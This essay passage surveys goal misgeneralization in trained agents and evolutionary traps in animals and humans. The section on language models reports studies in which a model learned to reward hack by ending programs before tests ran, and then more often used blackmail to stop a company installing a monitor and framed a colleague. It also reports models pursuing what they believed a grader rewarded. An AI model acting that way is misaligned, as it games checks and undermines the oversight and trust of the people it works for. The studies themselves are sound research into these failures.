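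In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received 50 measurements from each square. The method still worked well when the designer's reward was a simple weighted sum of the measurements. Both robots did worse when a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the program was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because its candidate rewards were weighted sums of the measurements, while the behaviour it had to explain came from planning on the classified map.

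A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. To compare possible rewards, the method has to solve many planning problems, which takes a lot of computation in a complex environment. It also can't recover the true reward if it isn't among the candidates. The worst case depends on what the robot compares each plan with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing plans with typical behaviour on the training map, but they expected the right comparison to vary with the situation.

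Their assumption about the designer fits tuned intrinsic rewards well, since a search selects these rewards for producing good results in certain environments. But their experiments model an agent that plans nearly perfectly. Many tuned rewards compensate for an agent's weaknesses, so a program that ignored those weaknesses could misinterpret the rewards. For instance, it might infer from the worm-eating bird's reward that the designer valued variety more than food. The general definition allows for such weaknesses because it includes a model of the agent, but someone would have to supply an accurate one.

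Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, extended the method to two rewards that conflict. In one example, an assistant has to book a flight for Alice, who asks for the shortest one but has usually bought the cheapest. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. Her request points to the one-hour flight, and her past purchases point to the nine-hour flight. But if a dollar and an hour matter equally to Alice, the five-hour flight is best. The assistant should therefore also consider intermediate rewards, which count both price and time, and ask Alice before booking.

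Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that an agent needs broader beliefs about the reward if it will use them in a new environment. In a familiar kitchen, a household robot needs only some reward that leads to the right behaviour there. In a different kitchen, two rewards that led to the same behaviour before may lead to different actions, so the robot's beliefs need to include the true one. The researchers also suggest that an uncertain agent should begin useful work but stop to ask before any step that would make one of the possible goals unreachable. They tested only a toy environment, where, for every method, beliefs broad enough to include the true reward gave the agent less information about what to do.

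## Goal misgeneralization in trained agents

An agent can learn from a correct reward and still do the wrong thing in a new environment. Many policies may earn the same reward in training, and some of them pursue things that merely coincided with the reward there. If the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for one of these other goals, the failure is called goal misgeneralization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which the goal people give a system does not accurately capture what they want.

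### A bonus for keys

One example is a maze with keys and chests, where each chest takes one key to open and the designer objective is the number of chests opened. The selection environments have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is useful. A search might well select an intrinsic reward of 1 for each chest plus 0.5 for each key, because keys are easier to find and the bonus helps the agent early in training. The agent then moves to mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, where 7 of the keys are useless.

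Here is what could happen with this reward and with two variations on it:

| Intrinsic reward | What the agent learned in training | What it does in the new mazes | If it keeps learning there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per chest, 0.5 per key | Collect every key | Collects useless keys and earns reward for them | Gets better at collecting useless keys |
| 1 per chest, 0.5 per key that a chest still needs | Collect every key | Collects useless keys and earns nothing for them | Learns to leave them |
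| 1 per chest, 0.5 per key, with all keys yellow in training | Collect anything yellow | Collects yellow gems and earns nothing for them | Learns to collect keys instead, including useless ones |

The plain key bonus fails as a reward because the seven useless keys are worth 3.5 and the three chests only 3, so an agent that is short of time may earn more by leaving the chests shut. When the bonus covers only keys that a chest still needs, the reward is right in both kinds of maze, and the agent fails because of what it learned from that reward, which is goal misgeneralization. The agent that collects yellow gems has both problems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also describes this combination.

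If learning stops when training ends, the agents in the first two rows behave identically in the new mazes, so an observer couldn't tell which fault was responsible. If learning continues, their behavior diverges because the plain bonus strengthens the habit while the corrected bonus removes it. Transfer loss doesn't capture this difference because it compares newly trained agents, which leaves out faults in an old policy.

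### When further learning comes too late

Further learning can correct a misgeneralized goal only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested an agent that learned continuously in a small world with up to ten trees. It received a reward of 1 for each tree it chopped, and trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and then received almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to chop mainly when at least seven trees were standing. But when Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent cut down every tree, and none could grow back, whatever the agent learned afterward.

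Agents can also keep pursuing old goals after being trained on new ones. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them again with a different object. They tested the resulting 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs of objects. Retrained agents still favoured features of their first goal, even features that the second goal lacked. One likely reason is that the second set of mazes contained only the new object, so a remaining attraction to the old one never reduced the agent's reward.

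The order of training mattered too. If both goals were red, for example, the second round strengthened the agent's preference for red, and the agent learned to value the new shape much less than it otherwise would have. Further learning is therefore most likely to remove an unwanted goal if the new environments penalize pursuing it.

### Coins, cheese and keys

The first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization used game-playing networks far smaller than current AI models. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) modified four games so that something that always accompanied the reward in training no longer did in testing.

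In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10. Nothing else earns reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, always with the coin at the far right. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

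The varied levels had taught the agents robust skills but not the intended goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it far less often in the test, and randomizing its position in more levels reduced misses further.

When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, agents trained with the coin at the far right scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or invisible, so they had apparently been hitting it by accident. But agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it wherever it was placed. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent also generalized correctly when it kept learning in the changed levels without reward information from them.

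More varied training did not always work so easily. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top right corner, and the agents learned to go to that corner. They then trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a small region around the corner. These agents still relied on the corner, even though the cheese was not always there, and kept doing so until the region was quite large.

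In another maze, an agent was trained to reach a yellow line that had no favoured location. When it was then tested with a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, since the training reward fitted "go to yellow things" equally well. Networks do not always generalize by colour, and in the mazes that Brown and Young used, shape usually mattered more.

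The last game was the original version of the keys-and-chests game. Agents earned reward only for opening chests, and training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes they spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys at the edge of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to pursue keys because keys were more common than rewards and usually led to them. A designer might deliberately add a bonus for keys for the same reasons.

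### Following the wrong guide

Shah and colleagues found a case of goal misgeneralization that nobody had designed the training to produce. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order often accompanied the agent. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner disappeared.

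Shah and colleagues then gave the agent a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully, repeatedly losing reward, and did far worse than a random policy. It received its recent rewards as input, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. This is a failure of capability, and it loses less reward because an agent that does nothing useful usually scores about 0 or 1.

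This contrast is built into the definition that Shah and colleagues propose. A model shows goal misgeneralization in a new setting if

- it could do the intended task there, at least after a little tuning;
- its behaviour does not fit the intended goal;
- its behaviour does fit some other goal.

They add that many of their examples were deliberate constructions and so say little about how often the problem occurs in practice.

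### Levels that tell two goals apart

A few varied levels were enough in CoinRun, but a designer may not know what to vary. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied training methods that select the useful levels automatically, and worked out when ordinary training can go wrong.

Suppose a mouse should find cheese, which is the true goal, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. A level is one particular maze, with the cheese in one particular place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels as follows:

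- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Any maze with the cheese in the corner qualifies.
- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible score on the true goal. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere qualify for some C, because the mouse could go to the corner and stay there.

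In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, C-distinguishing levels become more common, rising from a fraction α of levels in training to a larger fraction β after deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. The shift is dangerous when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

Ordinary training maximizes the average score and stops when it gets close to the maximum, say within ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if scores run from 0 to 1 and α is no larger than ε, at least one policy that pursues the proxy perfectly everywhere will score within ε of the maximum in training. After deployment, that policy's average score is more than βC below the best possible. For example, suppose one training level in 1,000 and every deployment level is distinguishing, with C = 0.9. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 in training and more than 0.9 after deployment. Training could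 produce this mouse, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

### Why regret finds the rare levels

The remedy is minimax-regret training, in which an adversary chooses the agent's training levels. The adversary searches for levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible score in a level, is highest. The agent trains on those levels to reduce its maximum regret.

If a mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0.95 in each distinguishing level and none elsewhere, and 1 in 1,000 levels in the original mix is distinguishing, its average regret is only 0.00095, which is too small to affect ordinary training. If an adversary chooses only distinguishing levels, the average rises to 0.95, and the mouse has a strong incentive to learn to go to the cheese, even if the designer doesn't know that the corner is the proxy.

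An adversary that looked only for low scores might choose mazes where walls block all access to the cheese. The mouse would learn nothing from these mazes because every policy scores 0. Their regret is also 0, so an adversary that looks for high regret has no reason to choose them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the lowest achievable also scores within ε of the best possible on every mix of the levels. They assume that the agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy could be optimal in all of them. The lowest achievable maximum regret is therefore 0, and a policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on any mix. Conversely, any policy within ε of the best score on every mix must be one of these minimax-regret policies.

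This is a stronger guarantee than maximizing the worst score, which guarantees nothing if one level is unsolvable. But it covers only levels that the adversary can choose, and it weakens if the agent can't see everything relevant. For example, an agent that can't tell two mazes apart may have unavoidable regret in them, and it then has no incentive to reduce smaller regrets elsewhere.

The guarantee also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels. If training calculated regret from the plain key bonus, the same theorem would apply to that bonus, and the agent would learn to collect useless keys more reliably. Minimax regret can prevent goal misgeneralization, but it does not correct a faulty intrinsic reward.

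### Where regret training fell short

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze tasks. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried none and all. The last column shows roughly what share ordinary training needed before agents pursued the true goal:

| True goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
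|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Open chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

One study compared ordinary training with two regret-based methods. A form of prioritized level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to stored levels. Both methods generally chose levels that distinguish the true goal from a proxy more often than chance would, and their agents learned the true goal in some cases where such levels were too rare for ordinary training to succeed. When the cheese was usually in the corner, agents trained with every regret-based version learned the true goal with only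 1% distinguishing levels.

The experiments fell short of the theorem. The methods could replay only levels that had already come up, and in the main experiments their edits never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. As distinguishing levels became rarer, the methods found fewer of them and agents began to pursue the proxy again. In a separate test, ACCEL prevented the failure even with no distinguishing levels at the start, but only when its edits could create them.

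Regret was also hard to estimate, because the best possible score is usually unknown. The practical version substituted the highest score the agent had achieved in that level. Suppose a maze has three reachable chests but the agent has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is 0 but its true regret is two chests, so the adversary skips a level that the agent still needs to train on. In the keys-and-chests task, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. ACCEL was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero when an algorithm calculated the true best score for each maze, but few real tasks allow this calculation.

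### Habits that spread in language models

Language models also learn from faulty rewards, and what they learn can carry over to settings where those rewards never applied. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which the company's models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. The main cause was a reward for following a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, answers with these words tended to earn a higher reward than other answers to the same problem.

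The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with or without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI suggests that the behavior spread partly because later training reused text the models had written.

The models' mentions of goblins do not meet the definition of goal misgeneralization. The models still did what users asked, and a stray metaphor is a habit of style. If mentioning goblins were a goal that the models competently pursued, they could have done it in every answer.

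Jose and Stastny (2026) report a more serious case in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by reward hacking, that is, by exploiting loopholes such as ending the program before the tests ran. The instructions hinted at how to do this. By the end of training, the models that learned to hack did so almost every time.

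Jose and Stastny then tested the models in unrelated situations. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor the model. In another, a trading assistant could frame a human colleague to get its own program expanded. Misconduct rose in models that had learned to hack, but not in those that hadn't. It also stayed low when the training instructions described hacking as acceptable, although Golechha, Black and Bloom had found no measurable benefit from such instructions in an earlier replication.

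The hacking itself is not goal misgeneralization, because training rewarded it. The blackmail and framing come closer, since training rewarded neither and both take some skill. But the study gives no evidence of a particular goal. Its overall score averages ten measures of quite different misconduct, and Jose and Stastny did not test whether a single goal explained them all. Individual conversations may meet the definition, but the study as a whole shows a broad change in conduct.

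### Whether behaviour can settle what the goal is

An agent's behaviour always fits more than one goal, so even in the clearest cases nobody can tell from what it does which goal it has. The CoinRun agent, for example, might have been trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of each level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the general problem goal-environment ambiguity, in which two goals have the same optimal policies in every training environment. More data from those environments cannot distinguish the two goals, and the same limit applies to inferring rewards from an expert's behaviour.

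Langosco and colleagues tried to determine whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the end wall or just moving right by letting it pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases, so the wall was not its destination. But PPO also trains a critic, which estimates future reward, and its estimate was highest just before the wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. The critic's estimates thus suggest that the goal was the wall, while the agent's behavior suggests that it was moving right, which makes it harder to say that the agent had a single internal goal.

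Behavioural definitions avoid this difficulty by making weaker claims about the agent. Shah and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which explains a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had goals. Their definition doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally or want to achieve it. Several goals may fit the agent's behaviour, as long as the intended one does not. CoinRun is therefore a case of goal misgeneralization whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall.

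Langosco and colleagues make the idea more precise by comparing how well an agent's path is explained by pursuit of a goal and by a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. They count a policy as misgeneralizing its goal if it earns low reward and the goal explains its path better. In their test on scripted paths in a 20 × 20 grid, the probability that the agent was pursuing a goal was 0.9999 for a path to the wrong place and 0.07 for one that mostly wandered. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition lacks a formal criterion for low reward.

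Goals that fit an agent's behaviour equally well today may predict different behaviour in the next environment, and how the agent will behave there is what a designer most needs to know. Attributing a goal is therefore more useful if it predicts something new. Brown and Young tested this by using some pairs of objects to give every object a score for each agent, then using the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in other pairs. The predictions were right about 90% of the time, although training had never required consistent choices between objects. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues for also examining representations inside the network that play the role of goals. It warns that if an agent plans with a wrong goal, improving its model of the world may only make it better at pursuing that goal.

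When the grader rewards what users want, a language model that pursues reward looks the same as one that tries to do what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) separates the two by training models on artificial documents that make them believe the grader rewards something users or developers don't want. Versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training often did what they believed the grader rewarded, and did so increasingly as training went on. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to hack rewards raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33% to 86%.

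This method depends on the documents really changing what a model believes, and Jose and Stastny found a reason for caution. They used similar documents to teach a model that reward hacking was acceptable. The model then endorsed hacking, even when challenged, but after it learned to hack, it behaved worse than models that had not been trained on the documents.

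## Animal and human drives in changed environments

Animals inherit drives such as hunger, thirst and sexual desire, which natural selection favoured because they raised reproductive success in past environments. These drives are intrinsic rewards, and reproductive success, or fitness, is the designer objective. Because nobody can rerun the selection, the evidence that a drive suits only some environments comes from field experiments, diet trials and population records. This evidence is strongest for insects. Some mayflies, for example, lay their eggs on roads, where none can hatch. In humans, the clearest example is sex with contraception, which satisfies sexual desire but prevents conception.

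### What has to be shown

An evolutionary mismatch is a trait that served fitness in ancestral environments but serves it less well in a changed one. Manus (2018), in *Evolutionary mismatch*, defines it genetically, as versions of genes that selection used to favour but no longer does. ProSocial World's *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (2024) uses a wider definition that includes traits which never helped. For example, birds on remote islands often have no fear of mammals, which is disastrous when rats or cats arrive. Fearlessness may have saved the birds time before then, or it may have spread by chance because fear had no use there.

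An evolutionary trap is a narrower idea, about how an animal responds to a cue. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman introduced the term in 2002 in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*. To show that a trap exists, a biologist has to identify a cue that used to predict a good outcome, a change that ended that connection, the animal's continued response to the cue, and the resulting drop in survival or reproduction.

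Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, identify traps in habitat choice by comparing the options open to an animal at the same time. Showing that animals do worse after a change isn't enough, because the new environment may be worse for any animal, whatever its drives. A habitat is a trap if the animal likes it at least as much as another available habitat where it would survive or reproduce better. They call this an equal-preference trap if the animal likes both habitats equally, and a severe trap if it prefers the worse one.

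Robertson and Hutto found 45 papers presented as evidence of such traps, but only eight measured preference in a reasonable way, and only five met all the criteria. Many of the others inferred preference from how crowded each habitat was, which can mislead because dominant animals may drive weaker ones out of the habitat they all prefer.

### Why selection favours a taste for sugar

An animal that understood the world perfectly and cared only about its number of descendants would never be trapped. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask why humans instead want food and sex for their own sake. They argue that selection can easily strengthen or weaken a taste for carrots, but would have great difficulty building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on health. A person also can't learn by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births, because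 the results take too long to appear.

In their model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as a meal. Success means surviving to reproduce. Let Δ be the true difference that accepting makes to the probability of success, and δ the agent's estimate of that difference. Success is worth 1 to the agent, and the act of accepting has a value of its own, y. The agent accepts if

y + δ > 0

although the best rule for fitness would be to accept if Δ > 0. If the estimates are always right, δ equals Δ and the best y is zero. Once they are imperfect, some other y will almost always do better. Tuned rewards likewise help only agents with limitations, as Bratman and colleagues noted.

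Some invented numbers show how a good y can later misfire:

| Situation | True effect on success (Δ) | Agent's estimate (δ) | Choice with y = 0 | Choice with y = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral meal, with a famine coming | +0.05 | −0.03 | Reject (wrong) | Accept (right) |
| Ancestral hunt, very dangerous | −0.10 | −0.12 | Reject (right) | Reject (right) |
| Modern meal, with no famine coming | −0.05 | −0.05 | Reject (right) | Accept (wrong) |

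The taste for food compensates for the agent's failure to expect famine. In the last row, the agent makes no error but still eats, because the taste remains even when there is no error to correct. Similarly, people can want a dessert even when they know exactly what it will do to them.

Samuelson and Swinkels add that a drive only needs to cover what the agent's other drives and knowledge leave out. An agent that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need a separate taste for courtship. They suggest that moths, which can't work out the benefits of meeting other moths, have a taste for flying towards light instead.

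### Beetles on beer bottles

The most famous trap involves the Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli*. Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* describes how males fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females. The females are golden brown and covered in small dimples. The 370-millilitre beer bottles that drivers threw from their cars in Western Australia were also golden brown and dimpled near the base.

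In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz noticed male beetles trying to mate with discarded bottles. They placed four bottles on open ground, and within half an hour two had attracted beetles. Their 1983 paper, *Beetles on the Bottle*, quoted in KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), reports that six males mounted the bottles and none left unless the researchers removed it. One stayed while ants bit its genitals. Beer was not what attracted them, since the bottles had long been dry and the males ignored the open end.

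The cue and the response are clear, but how much the response reduces males' fitness is less clear. The small field test offered males no females to choose from. Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, write that males ignored fertile females nearby, which would make the trap severe, though they give no counts. A male on a bottle loses time and may die, but measuring the loss of fitness would require comparing how many offspring males fathered in places with and without bottles.

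Reports conflict on how much the bottles affected the beetle population. According to KUNC, brewers removed the bumps after learning that the bottles had a noticeable effect on the population. Mitchell (2016) reports that the bottles were thought to affect reproduction but not to threaten the beetles' survival. Neither account gives population figures. Mitchell also reports that the males had become interested in brightly coloured safety equipment. If so, changing the bottle removed one trigger for the drive but left the drive unchanged.

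### Mayflies on asphalt

Researchers have run choice experiments on mayflies. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, watched six species near Budapest, at a mountain creek that a road follows and sometimes crosses. Females mated above the road and laid their eggs on it. Each female's packet holds 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and every egg laid on asphalt dies.

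Kriska and colleagues suspected that mayflies lay eggs on roads because of how roads polarize light. Light reflected off a smooth horizontal surface vibrates mostly in the horizontal direction, and many water insects use this to find ponds and streams. People had earlier suggested that wet roads shine like water, or that swarms use roads as landmarks, but the mayflies also laid eggs on dry roads, and they don't normally lay on landmarks.

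They laid sheets of different materials on the road at dusk and counted landings on a square of 10 centimetres. These are totals for one species over 24 counts on one evening, added up from their records:

| Surface | Share of reflected light that is polarized | Landings |
|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 55% | 651 |
| Matt black cloth | 9% | 29 |
| Shiny aluminium foil | 3% | 12 |
| Matt white cloth | 3% | 2 |

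Darkness, shininess and warmth do not explain why the mayflies preferred the plastic, because the black cloth was about as dark, the foil was also shiny, and the sheets were equally warm. When Kriska and colleagues held the plastic upright, so that the polarization was no longer horizontal, it stopped attracting the mayflies. Insects netted above the plastic and released over another sheet flew back to the plastic. After the swarming ended, the mayflies settled to rest on all the sheets alike, which suggests that polarization matters to them mainly when they are looking for water.

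Dry asphalt polarized 31% of the light it reflected, and dark, smooth patches drew more mayflies than pale, rough ones. In many places, ripples and light returning from the stream bed made light from the creek less strongly and less evenly polarized. Kriska and colleagues conclude that asphalt can be a supernormal stimulus, a cue that provokes a stronger response than the natural one it resembles. They didn't give mayflies a direct choice between road and water under equal conditions, so the claim that insects prefer the road depends partly on these light measurements. Roads also have open sky above them, which mayflies need for mating, and the warm surface keeps the swarm going about 15 minutes longer. Robertson and Hutto still regard this as one of the best-supported traps, and the fitness cost is very clear.

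*How can Asphalt Roads Extend the Range of In Situ Polarized Light* (Egri, Pereszlényi and colleagues, 2017) reports that female mayflies flying upstream can turn off at a bridge and follow the road. Science News' *Confused mayflies wreak havoc on a Pennsylvania bridge* describes lamps that lure the insects up from a river to lay their eggs on the roadway. Knowing which cue misleads the insects makes remedies possible. Robertson and Blumstein cite an experiment in which lamps at the foot of a bridge kept mayflies near the water, where they laid their eggs successfully.

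### What makes a trap severe

A bad option does more damage if animals prefer it. Suppose 1,000 animals choose between a good patch, where each leaves two offspring, and a trap, where each leaves none. They leave about 1,000 offspring if they choose at random, but only 200 if 90% choose the trap.

Robertson, Rehage and Sih (2013) surveyed 445 studies in *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps*. Zimmer (2013), in *Freeing Animals From Our Evolutionary Traps*, reports that 86% of the severe traps combined danger with an unusually strong attraction. Invasive species created the most traps, followed by farming and forestry. Robertson and colleagues predict that a trap will work better if it closely resembles a cue that was reliable in the past, especially if ignoring that cue was harmful. For example, a frog that snaps at every small light on a tree will occasionally swallow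 a Christmas bulb, but for most of its ancestors' history, ignoring such lights would have meant missing a meal.

A trap can also form when the cue stays the same. Robertson and Blumstein describe a case in Israel where people planted trees in an endangered lizard's preferred habitat. The trees gave predatory birds somewhere to perch, and one of the lizard's two remaining populations died out.

Such direct evidence of population loss is rare. According to Robertson and Blumstein, the belief that traps endanger whole populations comes almost entirely from simulations. *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* (Hale, Treml and Swearer, 2015) presents a model in which traps do the most harm when they make up much of the habitat, sharply reduce fitness and strongly attract animals. About half of the species known to be in traps are threatened with extinction, a higher share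 than among birds, mammals or amphibians generally. But this may be because biologists study rare species more closely and so find more of the traps that affect them.

Learning can free some animals from evolutionary traps. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* discusses how an animal that meets a new food or predator first responds with its old rule and may then revise it. Revising the rule requires a second chance, but *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* points out that some traps allow only one response in a lifetime. A mayfly that drops its eggs on a road and dies cannot correct its mistake, and neither can an agent that has cut down its last tree. For such animals, either the drive itself has to evolve or people have to change the environment.

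### Human appetite

The usual account of overeating has the same form. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* describes the human taste for sweetness as an if–then rule: if food is sweet, eat it at once. This rule worked when sweetness meant ripe fruit that would soon be gone. *Eating Disorders* adds that people in rich countries now have plenty of energy-dense, highly rewarding food and spend less energy to obtain it than their ancestors did. The account therefore claims that modern food leads people to eat more and that modern life leads them to burn less energy. Researchers have tested both claims, with quite different results.

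Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues tested how ultra-processed food affects how much people eat in *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (2019). Ultra-processed foods are industrial products made largely from refined ingredients and additives, such as packaged snacks and many ready meals. Twenty adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks and could eat as much as they liked. They spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. They ate about 500 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, while they lost 0.9 kilograms on the unprocessed diet.

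This is strong evidence that the food people are offered can change how much they eat within days, but weaker evidence for the explanation based on sweetness. Hall and colleagues had matched the meals for sugar, fat, fibre and total calories on offer, and participants rated the two diets as about equally pleasant. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the solid food in them held more calories per gram. Participants may therefore have eaten more because they felt full too late, not because the food was especially tempting. A mismatch could still be responsible, since signals of fullness presumably evolved with food that was bulkier and slower to chew, but the mismatched trait would then be those signals rather than the taste for sweetness.

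A longer trial, *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight and cardiometabolic health* (2025), qualifies the result. Dicken and colleagues delivered food to 55 adults in England, who were to spend eight weeks on a minimally processed diet and eight weeks on an ultra-processed one, both of which followed British government guidelines. People lost weight on both diets, about 2% of their body weight on the minimally processed one and 1% on the ultra-processed one. Most participants had been eating a lot of ultra-processed food before the trial, so even the ultra-processed diet was probably an improvement on what they were used to.

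Studies have given the second claim little support. Pontzer, Raichlen and colleagues (2012), in *Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity*, measured the daily energy use of 30 Hadza adults, who live by hunting and gathering in Tanzania. The Hadza were far more active than people in Western countries, but their total energy use, adjusted for body size, was about the same. *Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum* (McGrosky and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 4,213 adults in 34 populations, including foragers, farmers and city dwellers. Adjusted for body size, people in richer populations did use somewhat less energy, but this explained only about a tenth of their additional obesity. McGrosky and colleagues attribute most of the rest to diet, but that conclusion is less secure than the finding about energy use, because they estimated diets indirectly and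 the populations differ in many ways besides food.

Samuelson and Swinkels offer a different explanation for part of the struggle over food. Suppose that seeing an uneaten steak makes a person feel worse. The discomfort adds to the incentive to eat a steak already on the table, but not to the incentive to go hunting for one. This is useful if people can judge the dangers of today's hunt better than the chance of next year's famine. They can then stay at home when hunting looks unwise, but will rarely refuse food in front of them. Samuelson and Swinkels therefore deny that the inner conflict is simply a result of mismatch. In their explanation, cashews are hard to resist on the coffee table and easy to leave in the pantry because this kind of temptation was useful in the past. The two explanations are compatible, because a useful response to the sight of food could become harmful where food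 is always in sight.

### Health is not fitness

None of these diet studies measured how many children people had. They show harm to health, or a risk of it, but a trait can damage health without reducing fitness. *The Evolutionary Misfit* describes selection as producing bodies good enough for reproduction yet poorly suited to long-term health. A heart attack at 70 might deprive grandchildren of some help, but it probably has little effect on a person's number of descendants, because people have almost always finished having children by then.

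ProSocial World calls such a disease a mismatch because it causes suffering. That is reasonable for medicine, but it measures failure against what people want rather than what selection favoured. The distinction matters for any comparison with tuned rewards, because if the designer's objective is fitness, a sweet tooth that causes diabetes in old age may still be a successful reward.

Diet might also affect reproduction directly. Preston and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of ultra-processed food consumption on male reproductive and metabolic health*, put 43 young men on ultra-processed and unprocessed diets for three weeks each. On the ultra-processed diet, the men gained more weight, even when both diets supplied the same calories, and had a drop in a hormone involved in making sperm. A trial this short can't show whether men who eat this way father fewer children.

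### Sex without children

Contraception can improve people's health while lowering their reproductive fitness. A couple who use it may be healthier, richer and happier than they would have been with six children, yet leave no descendants. About 870 million women used modern contraceptives in 2021, by the World Health Organization's count. Their sexual desire still works as a drive because it leads to sex, but sex no longer reliably leads to births.

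Samuelson and Swinkels's argument about courtship suggests why selection left this gap. As long as sex regularly produced babies and parents cared for them, a separate desire for a particular number of children would have added little. People do want children, often intensely, but family size depended less on that wish in the past than it does now.

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world average at about 2.25 births per woman, down from about 5 in 1950. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself without immigration. South Korea's rate was 0.72 in 2023 and 0.75 in 2024. If the 2024 rate lasted, every 100 people would be followed by about 36 in the next generation and 13 in the one after.

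Contraception alone can't explain this. In France, births began to fall in the late eighteenth century, long before the pill, as couples relied on withdrawal and abstinence. Modern methods make it easier to have fewer children, but something else has to explain why people want fewer. There are several candidates:

- Economists point to cost. Schooling makes each child more expensive, and better-paid work for women makes time spent on childcare more costly. Parents also need fewer births when nearly all children survive.
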